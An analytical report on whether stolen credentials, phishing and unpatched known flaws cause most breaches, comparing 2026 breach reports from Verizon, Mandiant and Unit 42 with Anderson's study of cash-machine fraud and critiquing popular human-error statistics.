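# Mundane and exotic attacks: what breach data show, and what follows for security and AI risk

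## What makes an attack mundane or exotic?

A common claim in computer security is that stolen passwords, deceptive messages and known but unpatched software flaws cause most compromises of organisations. People who make this claim often conclude that defenders should focus on basic measures rather than on sophisticated attacks.

Most of the evidence comes from annual reports that tally real cases. One of the most cited is from Verizon, the US telecommunications company. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), the 19th edition, covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. An incident is an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party has demonstrably obtained data, so an attack that only knocks a website offline is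 an incident but usually not a breach. The Verizon team advises that "the fundamentals still matter most", meaning things like knowing what equipment one owns, patching it with discipline and rehearsing the response to an attack. This is milder than the claim above, because the fundamentals can matter most without work on anything else being wasted.

People who work on AI risk have a similar disagreement. Some think everyday harms from AI deserve attention before alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend.

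Both disputes depend heavily on how "mundane" and "exotic" are defined. In this report, a mundane attack relies on a publicly known technique or flaw for which a standard defence exists. An exotic attack requires a secret flaw, covert tampering with a supplier, or an effort that few attackers could mount.

### An ordinary intrusion

Suppose an infostealer, a malicious program that copies saved passwords, infects an employee's home computer. One of the passwords opens the company's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to work remotely. The thief may have no interest in the company, but he can sell the access through what the US Department of Justice calls an "initial access broker" (*Russian citizen sentenced prison hacking US companies and enabling major cybercrime groups*), a specialist who gets into corporate networks and sells the way in to other criminals. In the brokers' offers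 that Hylender and colleagues examined, access through an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and through an administrator's account about $1,300.

The buyer logs in with the password. An initial access vector is the method an attacker first uses to enter a victim's systems. Here it is credential abuse, which means logging in with stolen, guessed or bought passwords, keys or tokens. The password alone would not have been enough if the company had required multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which a login also needs a second proof, such as a code from a phone.

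He could have come in another way. Phishing means sending a deceptive message and waiting for somebody to act on it. Pretexting means deceiving the victim in a live exchange, often by telephone, for instance by posing as the IT help desk. Or he could have exploited a known vulnerability, also called an n-day: a flaw that has become public and for which a patch exists, but which this company has not yet patched. (In Verizon's latest data the exploitation of vulnerabilities has overtaken credential abuse as the most common vector, at 31% of breaches against 13%.)

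An ordinary account gives limited access, so the intruder looks for wider privileges. He scans the network, extracts more passwords from the machines he can reach, and repeats this until he has administrator rights. Hylender and colleagues report a sharp rise in intruders who do this with the same remote-management software that IT departments use, which makes them hard to tell from real administrators. During the dwell time, the period between the compromise and its detection, the intruder copies the company's files, and the incident becomes a breach.

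Then he runs ransomware, which encrypts the victim's systems so that he can demand payment for restoring them. He can also threaten to publish the files he copied. According to the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian national pleads guilty conspiracy use ransomware*, the criminals behind the Nefilim strain looked up their victims' net worth and size, and their ransom notes typically warned that they would publish the stolen data on "Corporate Leaks" websites.

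"Mundane" describes only an attack's method, and cheap entry can still lead to expensive harm. Aleksei Volkov, a broker from St Petersburg, sold a ransomware group access to victims' networks for an initial $1,000 in bitcoin plus a cut of any ransom, according to Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025). The ransom demands ranged from $300,000 to $15 million, and two of at least eight confirmed victims paid about $1.5 million between them, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. The Department of Justice put the actual losses from the attacks he facilitated at over $9 million.

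Nearly every step in this story has a standard countermeasure. MFA blocks logins that use only the bought password, limited privileges slow the spread, and backups reduce the pressure to pay. These measures, along with prompt patching and similar ones, are the basic controls, which security people often call cyber hygiene.

### Three meanings of "exotic"

People call an attack sophisticated because the flaw was secret, the technique was difficult, or the attacker was powerful. Sometimes all three are true. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, describes attacks on mobile phones that chained three or more separate flaws, and singles out commercial surveillance vendors for finding new ways past phones' latest protections. But attacks often have only some of these features, so calling one sophisticated doesn't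 make clear which it has.

In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, began an intrusion at Microsoft. The group used a password spray, which means trying a handful of very common passwords across a number of accounts. One guess worked on an old test account that did not have MFA (Microsoft, *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack*, 2024). Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, after a dwell time of roughly six or seven weeks (Microsoft, 2024). By then the group had taken emails from members of the senior leadership and from cybersecurity and legal staff, and it seems to have begun by looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached source code, but later disclosed that they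 had accessed source code repositories and internal systems (ITPro, *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*).

A state intelligence service got into Microsoft by guessing the password to a test account. The steps around that guess took more skill. The service kept the number of attempts low to avoid triggering lockouts, and it routed its traffic through the internet addresses of ordinary households, so looking for suspicious addresses was useless. From the test account, it took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It then created malicious applications and used the old one to grant them access to mailboxes.

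Microsoft presented the episode as a reminder of the risk from "well-resourced nation-state threat actors". In *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) instead asked how a test account could have access to executives' email, and why it had no two-factor login. Microsoft was classifying the attack by who carried it out, while Schneier was classifying it by the technique used. Schneier's classification is more useful for deciding where defenders should spend their effort, because a standard defence existed at the point of entry. Microsoft wrote that its current policies would require MFA if the same team set up that account today.

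The reverse case is a secret flaw that takes little skill to exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available, and some zero-days are simple command injection flaws. Many firewalls and VPN gateways have a web page for administrators. Such a page might have a box for testing the connection to another machine, and the software might paste whatever the user types into an operating system command. An attacker could then type an address, a separator and a command of their own, and the device would run both the test and the attacker's command. Exploiting memory corruption takes more skill, because the attacker has to overwrite a program's working memory precisely enough to take control of the program instead of crashing it.

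Charrier and colleagues found that injection flaws were common among the 2025 zero-days in web-facing business appliances, and called them "rudimentary avenues for initial access". Even when a zero-day is simple, the victim has no patch to install. The use of a zero-day also does not imply that a government is behind the attack. The same review describes an extortion campaign under the criminal brand CL0P that exploited a zero-day in Oracle's business software as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch came out.

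Attacks can also be classified by rarity, which again gives different results. Hylender and colleagues count how many known malicious programs and hacking tools use a given technique, and treat it as rare if no more than one does. A command-injection zero-day would probably count as common on this measure, because many tools attack web-facing software, even though nobody could have patched that particular flaw.

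### Where the line falls

In the rest of this report, zero-days and covert tampering with a supplier count as exotic, however simple the technique. The attacker's identity alone does not decide the category. Secrecy gets so much weight because a defender can patch a known flaw, but against an unknown one he has to rely on limiting the damage or noticing the intruder. By this definition the entry at Microsoft was mundane, though the concealment and the work that followed make the case as a whole borderline.

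A flaw can also go from exotic to mundane, sometimes within days, because it is exotic only until a patch appears. The same campaign may hit some victims before the patch and others after it. This timing matters when reading statistics, because many researchers take their list of urgent flaws from the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. An entry there shows that attackers have used the flaw, but not whether they started before or after the patch.

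Supply-chain intrusions, which reach victims through a compromised supplier, software update or connected service, are also hard to classify because only some are exotic. Hylender and colleagues give several examples. In the SolarWinds case, attackers compromised a software vendor and put a back door into its product, which is covert tampering and therefore exotic. In the campaign against customers of Snowflake, a company that hosts other firms' data, attackers logged in with stolen customer accounts. This is credential abuse and therefore mundane, even though it took place on a supplier's service. The Salesloft Drift campaign is harder to place. Attackers obtained the digital tokens that connected this add-on to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to take the customers' data. Using a stolen token is mundane, but the tokens were lost through a vendor's systems, which the customers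 did not control, so the case needs a flag.

Verizon's category of "third-party involvement" includes breaches through an ordinary vulnerability in a product the victim had bought, so it is far broader than a count of supply-chain intrusions like SolarWinds.

### Cash machines and the wrong threat model

The claim about mundane attacks is older than the breach reports. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave early empirical evidence for it in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He complained that cryptography lacked feedback about failures. Investigators publish the causes of aircraft crashes so that pilots can learn from them, but when a cryptographic system failed, its owner, usually a government, kept quiet. Banks were the next largest users of cryptography, so he studied cash machines.

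British banks generally denied that their systems could be at fault, and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of their own relatives. In 1992 hundreds of customers sued in the High Court in London, and the plaintiffs retained Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements, and searched the literature.

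The designers of these systems had worried mainly about keeping keys secret. In the common design, the bank computes a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret "PIN key". Anyone who learns that key can forge a card for any customer. Banks were therefore supposed to keep the PIN key inside a security module, essentially a computer in a safe, and to split other keys between two officials. The designers feared an attacker with the abilities of a government signals agency, who would break the encryption (cryptanalysis) or steal the keys by technical means.

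What Anderson found was mostly a good deal cruder:

- Staff stole. A bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank disbelieved the customer, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.
- Two men stood in cash-machine queues, watched people enter their PINs, and picked up the discarded tickets, on which the bank had printed the full account number. That was enough to make a working card.
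- Thieves intercepted cards and PINs in the post. By a trade-press estimate that Anderson cites, this accounted for 30% of all UK payment card losses.
- Criminals built false terminals. One group in the United States put a vending machine in a shopping mall that accepted any bank card and PIN, dispensed cigarettes and recorded the details.
- Banks handled PINs badly. One small institution issued the same PIN to every customer through a programming error.

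Anderson also listed many technical weaknesses in the encryption products. By one published estimate, searching for a key shared between banks would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time, which organised crime could easily afford. Yet only two of the technical cases he collected had led to losses, and he thought both could just as easily count as failures of implementation. He concluded that "the threat model was completely wrong". Designers had borrowed their assumptions from the military and had overestimated the skill of both the thieves and the banks that would install their products. He also thought that most computer security research and development had little relevance to real needs.

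Anderson was working for one side in a lawsuit, held some material back for legal reasons, and gave no breakdown of losses by cause beyond the figure for losses through the post. His cases establish that crude frauds were common and varied, but not that technical ones were absent, since a withdrawal with a forged card looks much the same in the bank's records however the forger learned the PIN. Anderson himself noted that organised crime had ignored cash machines for years in many countries, and that losses rose dramatically once it took an interest.

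Anderson's sorting also differs from the convention above, because he went by difficulty. One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes when anybody typed a certain fourteen-digit test sequence. A bank printed the sequence in its branch manual, and three years later a wave of thefts began, which lasted until the banks installed a software patch. Anderson lists this under simple frauds, and the technique was indeed very simple. But criminals were exploiting the flaw before the banks had patched it, so today it would probably count as a zero-day.

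Ten years later, Anderson's student Mike Bond and a colleague named Zielinski described an attack on the security modules that protect PINs. eWeek reported that the attack could find a customer's PIN in about 15 guesses on average, whereas blindly guessing four digits would take thousands. Anderson wrote in February 2003, in a message reproduced in *Something Else to Worry About*, that the flaws let bank insiders learn customers' PINs "almost trivially". The discovery came from research and is not evidence of thefts, so it does not contradict his account of what criminals were doing in 1993. But it means that the equipment had a serious weakness that his survey of actual frauds had not revealed.

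## How do attackers get in, according to breach reports?

Anderson had to collect cases of cash-machine fraud one at a time. Breach researchers now have far more material, though most of it reaches them second-hand. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) draws on cases from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers, government agencies and companies that investigate intrusions. Verizon, which publishes the report, adds incidents that have become public and cases from its own paid investigations.

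### How Verizon turns cases into percentages

The contributors keep their records in different formats, so Verizon converts every case into a common vocabulary called VERIS. It covers who acted, what they did, what they affected and what harm followed. One case can have several actions. If an intruder phishes an employee, logs in with her password and installs ransomware, the record will show a social action, a hacking action and a malware action. (This is why percentages in the DBIR can add up to more than 100.)

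Verizon includes an incident in its breach report only if the record has at least seven details filled in, with exceptions for confirmed breaches and for attacks that flood a service with traffic. The latest edition covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025.

A sample of more than 22,000 breaches has little random error, at most about 0.9 percentage points either way for the full set. But that margin doesn't account for bias in how the breaches were selected, and Verizon did not select them at random. Hylender and colleagues call theirs a sample of convenience. They acknowledge that it is more likely to include public breaches than classified ones, and that ransomware may be overrepresented because cases are so easy to find. The sample also omits breaches that nobody noticed.

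The vector figures show how recorded break-ins began, but not how likely a company is to have one. In an appendix to the DBIR, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue makes a similar point about ransomware. It was present in 48% of breaches, but that does not mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit by it, because the figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach.

### The 2026 ranking

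Verizon's ranking of how attackers first get in excludes breaches caused by staff mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, and by employees misusing their access. That leaves 20,023 breaches. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of them, up from 20% the year before. Phishing accounted for 16%, the same as the year before, while credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%. Pretexting accounted for 6%. Together, these four methods account for about two-thirds of the breaches.

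Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from reclassification, because pretexting is a new category in this list. Suppose a caller tells the help desk that she is an employee who has lost her phone, gets the employee's password reset, and logs in with the new password. That case now counts as pretexting, but it would probably have counted as credential abuse before. Without the new category, credential abuse would have stood at 16%, so reclassification explains about three points of the nine-point fall.

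Hylender and colleagues separated pretexting from phishing because the defences differ. Many companies train staff with fake phishing emails, but this does little to prepare a help desk for a persuasive caller. Help-desk staff need rules about what they may reset and for whom.

Suppose the same caller, once inside, exploits an unpatched flaw to reach a file server. Her attack includes pretexting, credential abuse and exploitation, but a ranking of first steps counts only the pretexting. In Verizon's data, credential abuse began 13% of breaches but appeared at some stage in 39%. Exploitation began 31% and appeared at some stage in 32%, though these two percentages have slightly different bases. So attackers in this sample used exploitation almost entirely to get in, whereas about two-thirds of the breaches involving credential abuse began some other way.

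A company choosing how to keep intruders out should look at how attacks begin. If it wants a point at which it could stop many kinds of attack, the count of methods used at any stage of a breach is more useful. Credential abuse is still the most common of the methods Verizon tracks when all stages are counted.

Verizon also checked whether leaked passwords led to ransomware by matching ransomware victims against records of infostealer infections and other credential leaks. About 73% of the victims had a leak within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the attack. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaks are common. The median small organisation in the data had seven in a year, or roughly one every seven weeks, so a leak in the three months before an attack would be unsurprising even if the attacker never used it.

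### What other investigators count

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, also found that exploits were the most common way in. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Attackers first got in through an exploit in 32% of the cases where investigators could identify the initial method. Voice phishing, which overlaps heavily with Verizon's "pretexting" category, came second at 11%. Email phishing fell to 6%, from 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2022, and stolen credentials fell from 16% in 2024 to 9% in 2025.

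The *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), from the response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. Its main finding is very different. According to the company's *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), "identity-based techniques" accounted for 65% of initial access and vulnerabilities for only 22%.

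| Source | Sample | Percentages are shares of | Leading first ways in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* | 20,023 breaches from many contributors, November 2024 to October 2025 | Breaches, leaving out staff errors and insider misuse | Exploitation 31%, phishing 16%, credential abuse 13%, pretexting 6% |
| Mandiant, all cases | Its own investigations in 2025 | Investigations with an identified vector | Exploits 32%, voice phishing 11%, prior compromise 10%, stolen credentials 9%, web compromise 8%, email phishing 6% |
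| Mandiant, ransomware | Its ransomware-related investigations in 2025 | Ransomware-related investigations | Prior compromise 30%, exploits 27%, brute force 20%, stolen credentials 10%, web compromise 10% |
| Mandiant, cloud | Its investigations of intrusions into clients' cloud systems in 2025 | Cloud investigations | Voice phishing 23%, third-party compromise 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14%, exploits 6% |
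| Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42 | More than 750 major incidents | Initial access across its cases | Identity-based techniques 65%, vulnerabilities 22% |

### Why the rankings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the investigators group their categories. Unit 42's 65% combines phishing, stolen credentials, brute force (guessing passwords in bulk) and insider activity, as Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) explains. A similar grouping of Verizon's data combines phishing, credential abuse and pretexting for a total of 35%, slightly more than exploitation. In Mandiant's data, voice phishing, stolen credentials, email phishing and insiders add up to 32%, the same as exploits. In both reports, exploitation is the most common single category, but deception and stolen logins together are at least as common.

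The wide grouping includes attacks that have little to do with identity. Mandiant counts a message as phishing whether the sender wants the reader to give up a password or to download malware, and MFA would not stop the download.

Even with similar groupings, Unit 42's ratio is about three to one, while the other two are close to even. Mandiant's cloud cases suggest one possible explanation. In those cases, the same four categories add up to 68% and exploits to only 6%, much closer to Unit 42's result. An investigator with many cloud clients would probably reach a ranking like Unit 42's, even if attackers behaved the same way everywhere.

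An investigator's figures also depend on which victims hire it, and victims are more likely to pay for outside help if the intrusion looks serious. Mandiant bases its statistics on what it calls targeted attack activity, and ransomware appeared in 13% of its investigations, compared with 48% of Verizon's breaches. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its cases, so many of the others might not meet Verizon's definition of a breach. Entry points also varied by region. Exploits were the entry point in 51% of Mandiant's cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but 28% in the Americas.

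Investigators also disagree about where an attack begins. Mandiant uses "prior compromise" for cases in which one group breaks in and hands the access to another. In its ransomware cases, the first group had most often got in through a web compromise, such as a malicious advertisement or a doctored website, but the table lists only the handover. If an access broker sells a stolen VPN password, Mandiant would probably count the buyer's intrusion under stolen credentials, but if the broker has already logged in and left a back door for the buyer, the intrusion counts as a prior compromise.

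The median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary for Google (Kutscher, 2026). The first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, in which case calling the first group's work a separate attack is mostly a matter of convention.

Finally, each investigator leaves out different cases. Verizon excludes insider misuse from its ranking, while Mandiant includes insiders, who made up 6% of its cases and were mostly North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Mandiant excludes cases where it could not identify how the attackers got in, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days when the owners kept logs for only 90 days, so the record of the entry was gone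 by the time anyone looked.

### Counting victims and counting campaigns

All these figures count victims or cases rather than campaigns. Suppose in one year twenty groups each break into five companies with stolen passwords, while one group uses a single software flaw to break into a hundred. Credential abuse and exploitation would each account for half of the victims, but credential abuse would account for twenty of the twenty-one campaigns.

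An insurer should count victims, because it wants to know how companies get breached. Counting campaigns is better for learning which methods most attackers choose, since a hundred victims of one flaw reflect one group's decision. Victim counts are also more volatile, because one successful campaign can change them a lot.

In 2025, for example, the malicious program that Mandiant's investigators met most often came from a single campaign, CL0P's extortion campaign against Oracle's business software. It turned up in 3.2% of investigations. Regional figures can move much further. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, exploits fell from 64% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Attackers' habits probably didn't change that much in a year. A few large campaigns in 2024, or a different set of clients, could produce the same drop.

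### How much of the 2026 rise is real?

This problem may affect Verizon's eleven-point rise in exploitation. The new edition covers many more breaches than earlier ones. Hylender and colleagues attribute this to having more contributors and to putting more effort into collecting data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups' activity. Some of the largest extortion campaigns, such as CL0P's, rely on a single flaw in widely used software. Bulk collection could therefore raise exploitation's share of breaches even if nothing had changed for the typical company.

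It would not take many such cases. Imagine that exploitation had stayed at 20% in the rest of the sample, and that every bulk-collected breach began with exploitation. If *b* is the bulk-collected share of the whole sample, then

0.20 × (1 − *b*) + *b* = 0.31

and *b* comes to about 0.14. In other words, about 2,750 breaches out of 20,023 could produce the entire rise. If only 60% of the bulk-collected breaches began with exploitation, it would take about 5,500.

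The other vectors provide a partial check on the sampling explanation. Adding 2,750 cases, all of them exploitation, would have lowered phishing from 16% to about 14% and credential abuse from 22% to about 19%. Phishing actually stayed at 16%, and credential abuse fell to 16% on the old definition. The simplest version of the sampling explanation therefore fits badly, although a more mixed batch of bulk data might fit better. Even without those 2,750 cases, exploitation would still narrowly lead at 20%, compared with just under 19% each for phishing and for credential abuse on the old definition.

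Other findings also seem to depend on the sample. In breaches classed as basic web application attacks, the Verizon team attributes the rise in exploitation to "several large cases" of unpatched software. After the team added contributors who negotiate and track ransom payments, its median payments for 2023 and 2024 differed from those it had already published. Data from ransomware groups have another weakness, because the groups repost old breaches, copy one another's and invent new ones to look more successful.

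However, some evidence from outside the breach sample suggests a real increase in exploitation. Verizon's partners scan the systems of more than 13,000 organisations for flaws in the KEV catalogue. The median organisation had 16 of these to patch in 2025, up from 11, and the median time to patch one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers therefore had more openings for longer, as one would expect if exploitation were really increasing.

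Mandiant's figures support the ranking more strongly than the jump. Exploits have led its list for six years running, so the top vector among its clients did not change in 2025. Attackers may have started treating other organisations as they already treated Mandiant's clients, or Verizon's sample may have become more like Mandiant's. Both are probably partly true. To separate the two effects, Verizon would need to publish its vector figures with and without the bulk-collected cases, preferably counted by campaign as well as by victim.

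### Which version of the claim survives?

These breach reports do not support the claim that most attackers first get in with stolen passwords. Credential abuse ranks third among initial access methods in Verizon's report and fourth in Mandiant's. The 39% figure for credential abuse counts its use at any stage of a breach, and Unit 42's identity category covers more than stolen passwords, so neither shows that stolen passwords alone begin most breaches.

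The wider claim, that stolen credentials, deception and unpatched known flaws together cause most compromises, has better support. In Verizon's data, phishing, credential abuse and pretexting begin 35% of breaches, and exploitation of flaws begins another 31%. If about half of those exploitation breaches involved flaws that already had a patch, mundane attacks would account for about half of all breaches. This calculation is conservative because it assumes that none of the remaining third of breaches were mundane.

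The vector figures can't show whether the condition holds, because they count zero-days together with flaws that have had a patch for two years. Kutscher writes that the "vast majority" of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures, and Palo Alto Networks blames most breaches on preventable gaps. These are experienced investigators' judgements about what victims could have done better, and an organisation can have preventable gaps even when the attacker enters through a flaw that nobody could have patched. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 all began as zero-days.

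## Does human error cause most breaches?

Some people go further than saying that most breaches come from preventable gaps and blame human error, usually citing a percentage. The most popular figures are 95%, 88% and about 60%. These come from different counts, based on different definitions of "human error".

### The 95% figure

The 2014 *Cyber Security Intelligence Index* from IBM's security services business drew on data from nearly 1,000 clients in 133 countries and on incidents investigated in 2013, according to SC Media's *"Human error" contributes to nearly all cyber incidents, study finds*. Human error was "a contributing factor" in more than 95% of those incidents, according to Awareity's *IBM Security Services 2014 Cyber Security Intelligence Index* (2015).

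An incident can have many contributing factors, and IBM counted many kinds of human error. Martin (2014) wrote on IBM's blog that the most common was opening an infected attachment or an unsafe link, but IBM also counted misconfigured systems, poor patching, default passwords and lost laptops. On this definition, any attack through a known vulnerability involves human error, because somebody should have installed the patch. The definition excludes little except zero-days and covert tampering with suppliers. The 95% is therefore closer to a count of mundane attacks than of careless employees.

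Other publications soon dropped the qualification. In June 2014, Security Magazine's *95% of Successful Security Attacks are the Result of Human Error* (2014) presented human error as the cause rather than a contributing factor. Oliver Wyman's *Governments Worldwide Have a Duty to Improve Public Cyber Literacy* (2020) stated that almost 95% of cybersecurity issues "can be traced back to human error", and gave an accidental click as an example. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) repeated the claim in nearly the same words at the start of a chapter. The figure probably still came from IBM, in which case the incidents behind it were at least eight years old by 2022.

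IBM's 2025 study of breach costs attributes 26% of breaches to human error, 23% to IT failure and 51% to malicious attacks, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*. These shares add up to 100%, so the study assigns each breach a single cause, and a phishing attack presumably counts as malicious. Most of the gap between the earlier 95% and 26% probably comes from this counting rule, not from any improvement in staff.

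### The 88% figure

Security companies often credit the 88% figure to Stanford University. In *Stanford Research*, a post on the blog of the training company KnowBe4, Sjouwerman (2021) wrote that researchers from Stanford and a security firm had found that employee mistakes cause about 88% of breaches. The firm, Tessian, sold email security. It produced the study, *The Psychology of Human Error* (2020), with help from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor. Bitdefender, another security company, also reported the 88% as the study's finding.

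The study could not have produced the 88% figure, because it asked workers about their own mistakes, and workers can't say what share of all breaches began with a mistake. Treasury Today's *Nearly half of employees admit to making mistakes* (2020) reports that Tessian surveyed 1,000 workers in the UK and 1,000 in the US, and that 43% said they had made mistakes at work with security repercussions. Tessian's own summary of the study, *Research Shows How To Prevent Mistakes Before They Become Breaches* (2020), doesn't include the 88% among the key findings.

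Tessian had already been quoting the number for about a year. Its *Why Do People Make Mistakes?* (2019) takes it from Verdict's *UK Data Breaches*, a news article about research by Kroll, a risk consultancy. Kroll had used a freedom of information request to get data on breaches that organisations reported to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). So the "Stanford" figure is very probably Kroll's count of British reports from 2017–18.

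Kroll counted 2,124 breaches from human error and 292 from malicious attacks, so human error accounted for 88% of the total. In the breakdown in Verdict Encrypt's *Human Error vs Malicious Attacks*, the largest groups of errors were data emailed to the wrong person (447), data posted or faxed to the wrong person (441) and lost or stolen paperwork (438). At least 960 of the 2,124 involved post, fax, paper or speech. Kroll classed all 51 phishing cases as malicious attacks. The 88% therefore has almost nothing to do with how hackers get in, although people mostly cite it in arguments about hackers.

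The total number of breaches is also uncertain. The Register's *Cock-ups, rather than conspiracies, top self-reported data breaches* (2018) puts the ICO's total for the year at 3,156 reported breaches. If Kroll was working from the same reports, about 740 were counted in neither group, and the known mistakes made up 67% of the total. All of these breaches were self-reported, and an organisation may never notice an intruder, whereas it usually learns about a misdirected letter when the wrong person opens it.

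Later analyses of reports to the same regulator gave widely varying figures. CybSafe, a company that works on security behaviour, blamed human error for 90% of the 2019 reports. KnowBe4's *Most British Breaches Traced to Human Error* (2020) reports that 45% of those breaches involved users falling for phishing, so CybSafe must have counted phishing as human error. Kroll did not, so the two results aren't comparable. ITPro's *GDPR fines just 6% of the total cost of data breaches* describes an analysis of 99,460 reports from April 2019 to December 2022 that put human error at 37%. Slaughter and May's *You've been warned* (2025) reports that about 75% of breaches in the first quarter of 2025 were "non-cyber", a category closer to Kroll's.

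### Verizon's "human element"

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses the more careful phrase "human element", which was present in 62% of breaches, up from 60% the year before.

Earlier editions had higher figures: 85% in 2021, 82% in 2022 and 74% in 2023. In those years Verizon counted errors, social engineering, the use of stolen credentials and deliberate misuse by insiders, so a clerk who sent a file to the wrong address was counted along with one who sold it. In 2024 Verizon excluded malicious misuse, because it wanted to measure what security awareness could affect, and the figure was 68%. Verizon described this as roughly unchanged from the year before, so the change in definition caused most of the apparent fall from 74%.

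A breach that involves stolen credentials may not involve any mistake by the employee they belong to. Thieves could, for example, take her password from a supplier's badly protected server and log in with it. Even so, readers tend to take the human element as a statement about staff behaviour. Robb (2021), in *Data Breach Report Emphasizes Cybersecurity's Human Element*, told human resources managers that employees' decisions and actions "do the most to keep the company safe".

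### One phishing case, three claims

Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email, apparently from the IT department, warning that her mailbox is almost full. She follows the link and types her password into a copy of the company's login page. The attacker then logs in as her and copies the customer files. He needs only her password because the company has put off introducing multi-factor authentication.

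"Human error caused this breach" could mean any of three things:

- **A person took part in the chain of events.** This is clearly true, but it is also a weak claim. People choose passwords, configure servers and install patches, so some person takes part in almost every breach.
- **A person erred.** The clerk did, if the standard is that staff should never enter a password on a page they reached by email. If the real IT department sends similar messages with similar links, it is less clear that she did anything unreasonable. Whoever put off MFA also made a mistake, and arguably a worse one.
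- **Changing the person's behaviour would have prevented the breach.** This is the claim that matters for deciding where to spend money, and it is the hardest to establish.

IBM's 2014 index would have counted the case as human error, and it seems CybSafe would have too. Kroll would have counted it as a malicious attack. Verizon would include it in its "human element" category. None of them tests whether different behaviour would have prevented the breach.

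If the clerk had ignored the email, this particular login would have failed. But attackers rarely write to only one employee. Suppose the same message goes to 50 people, each of whom has a 5% chance of giving up a password, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Now suppose that excellent training halves each person's chance to 2.5%. The company's chance of losing at least one password is still about 72%, and with 200 recipients it is over 99%. MFA, by contrast, would have stopped the attacker whichever employee had given up a password. (How well MFA works in practice is a separate question.)

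The clerk took part in the breach and probably erred, but changing her behaviour would have been an unreliable way to prevent it. Andrew Beckett of Kroll, quoted by Verdict Encrypt, said that most data breaches could be prevented by "human vigilance or the implementation of relatively simple security procedures". These two remedies are very different, and in the clerk's case the procedure is much better.

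### Error as a symptom

Accident researchers had this argument long before computer security researchers did. A common estimate is that human error contributes to 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, and safety researchers complain that this explains very little. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Sidney Dekker argues that an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, and that investigators should find out why the action made sense to the person at the time. He contrasts this with the old view that systems are basically safe and unreliable people break them. Paradies (2024), in *Are 95% of Data Security Breaches Caused by Human Error?*, applies similar reasoning to the 88% and 95% figures, treating human error as the starting point of an investigation rather than a root cause.

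Anne Adams and Angela Sasse had made a related case about passwords in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). They used a questionnaire and interviews to learn why employees broke password rules. People who had to remember several passwords and keep changing them wrote them down, or chose new ones that differed only slightly from the old. Security departments had set rules that were hard to follow and had explained little about the threats, yet they saw this behavior as carelessness. Adams and Sasse concluded that designers should fit security to how people work.

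The clerk's situation fits this account. In a survey of 1,000 UK employees for Tessian, 58% said there was pressure or an expectation at work to answer emails quickly. The same publication describes an experiment by the psychologists Helen Jones and John Towse, who asked more than 200 people to tell phishing emails from real ones. On average, participants judged about two-thirds of the emails correctly, and none judged them all correctly. A time limit made them slightly less accurate. Tessian sold software to catch the emails that people miss, so it had an interest in showing that people make these mistakes. Even so, a defence that requires every employee to judge every email correctly looks hopeless.

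A reasonable reply is that looking deeper into the system only moves the error to a manager, since somebody decided to put off MFA. Some attacks also reach a person before any technical control. At the help desk, for instance, the agent's decision is the defence against an impostor, so it matters a lot whether he follows the rule about calling back on a known number. People can be useful for stopping attacks even if blaming them explains little. Whether companies can make them better at this is an empirical question.

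### Does phishing training work?

Companies usually train staff with an annual course and fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks on a fake email lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method researchers call embedded training. Click rates from these exercises are easy to collect. In Verizon's data, simulated attacks by voice and text message had a median success rate 40% higher than those by email. But click rates alone can't show whether training helps, because that requires a comparison with similar people who weren't trained.

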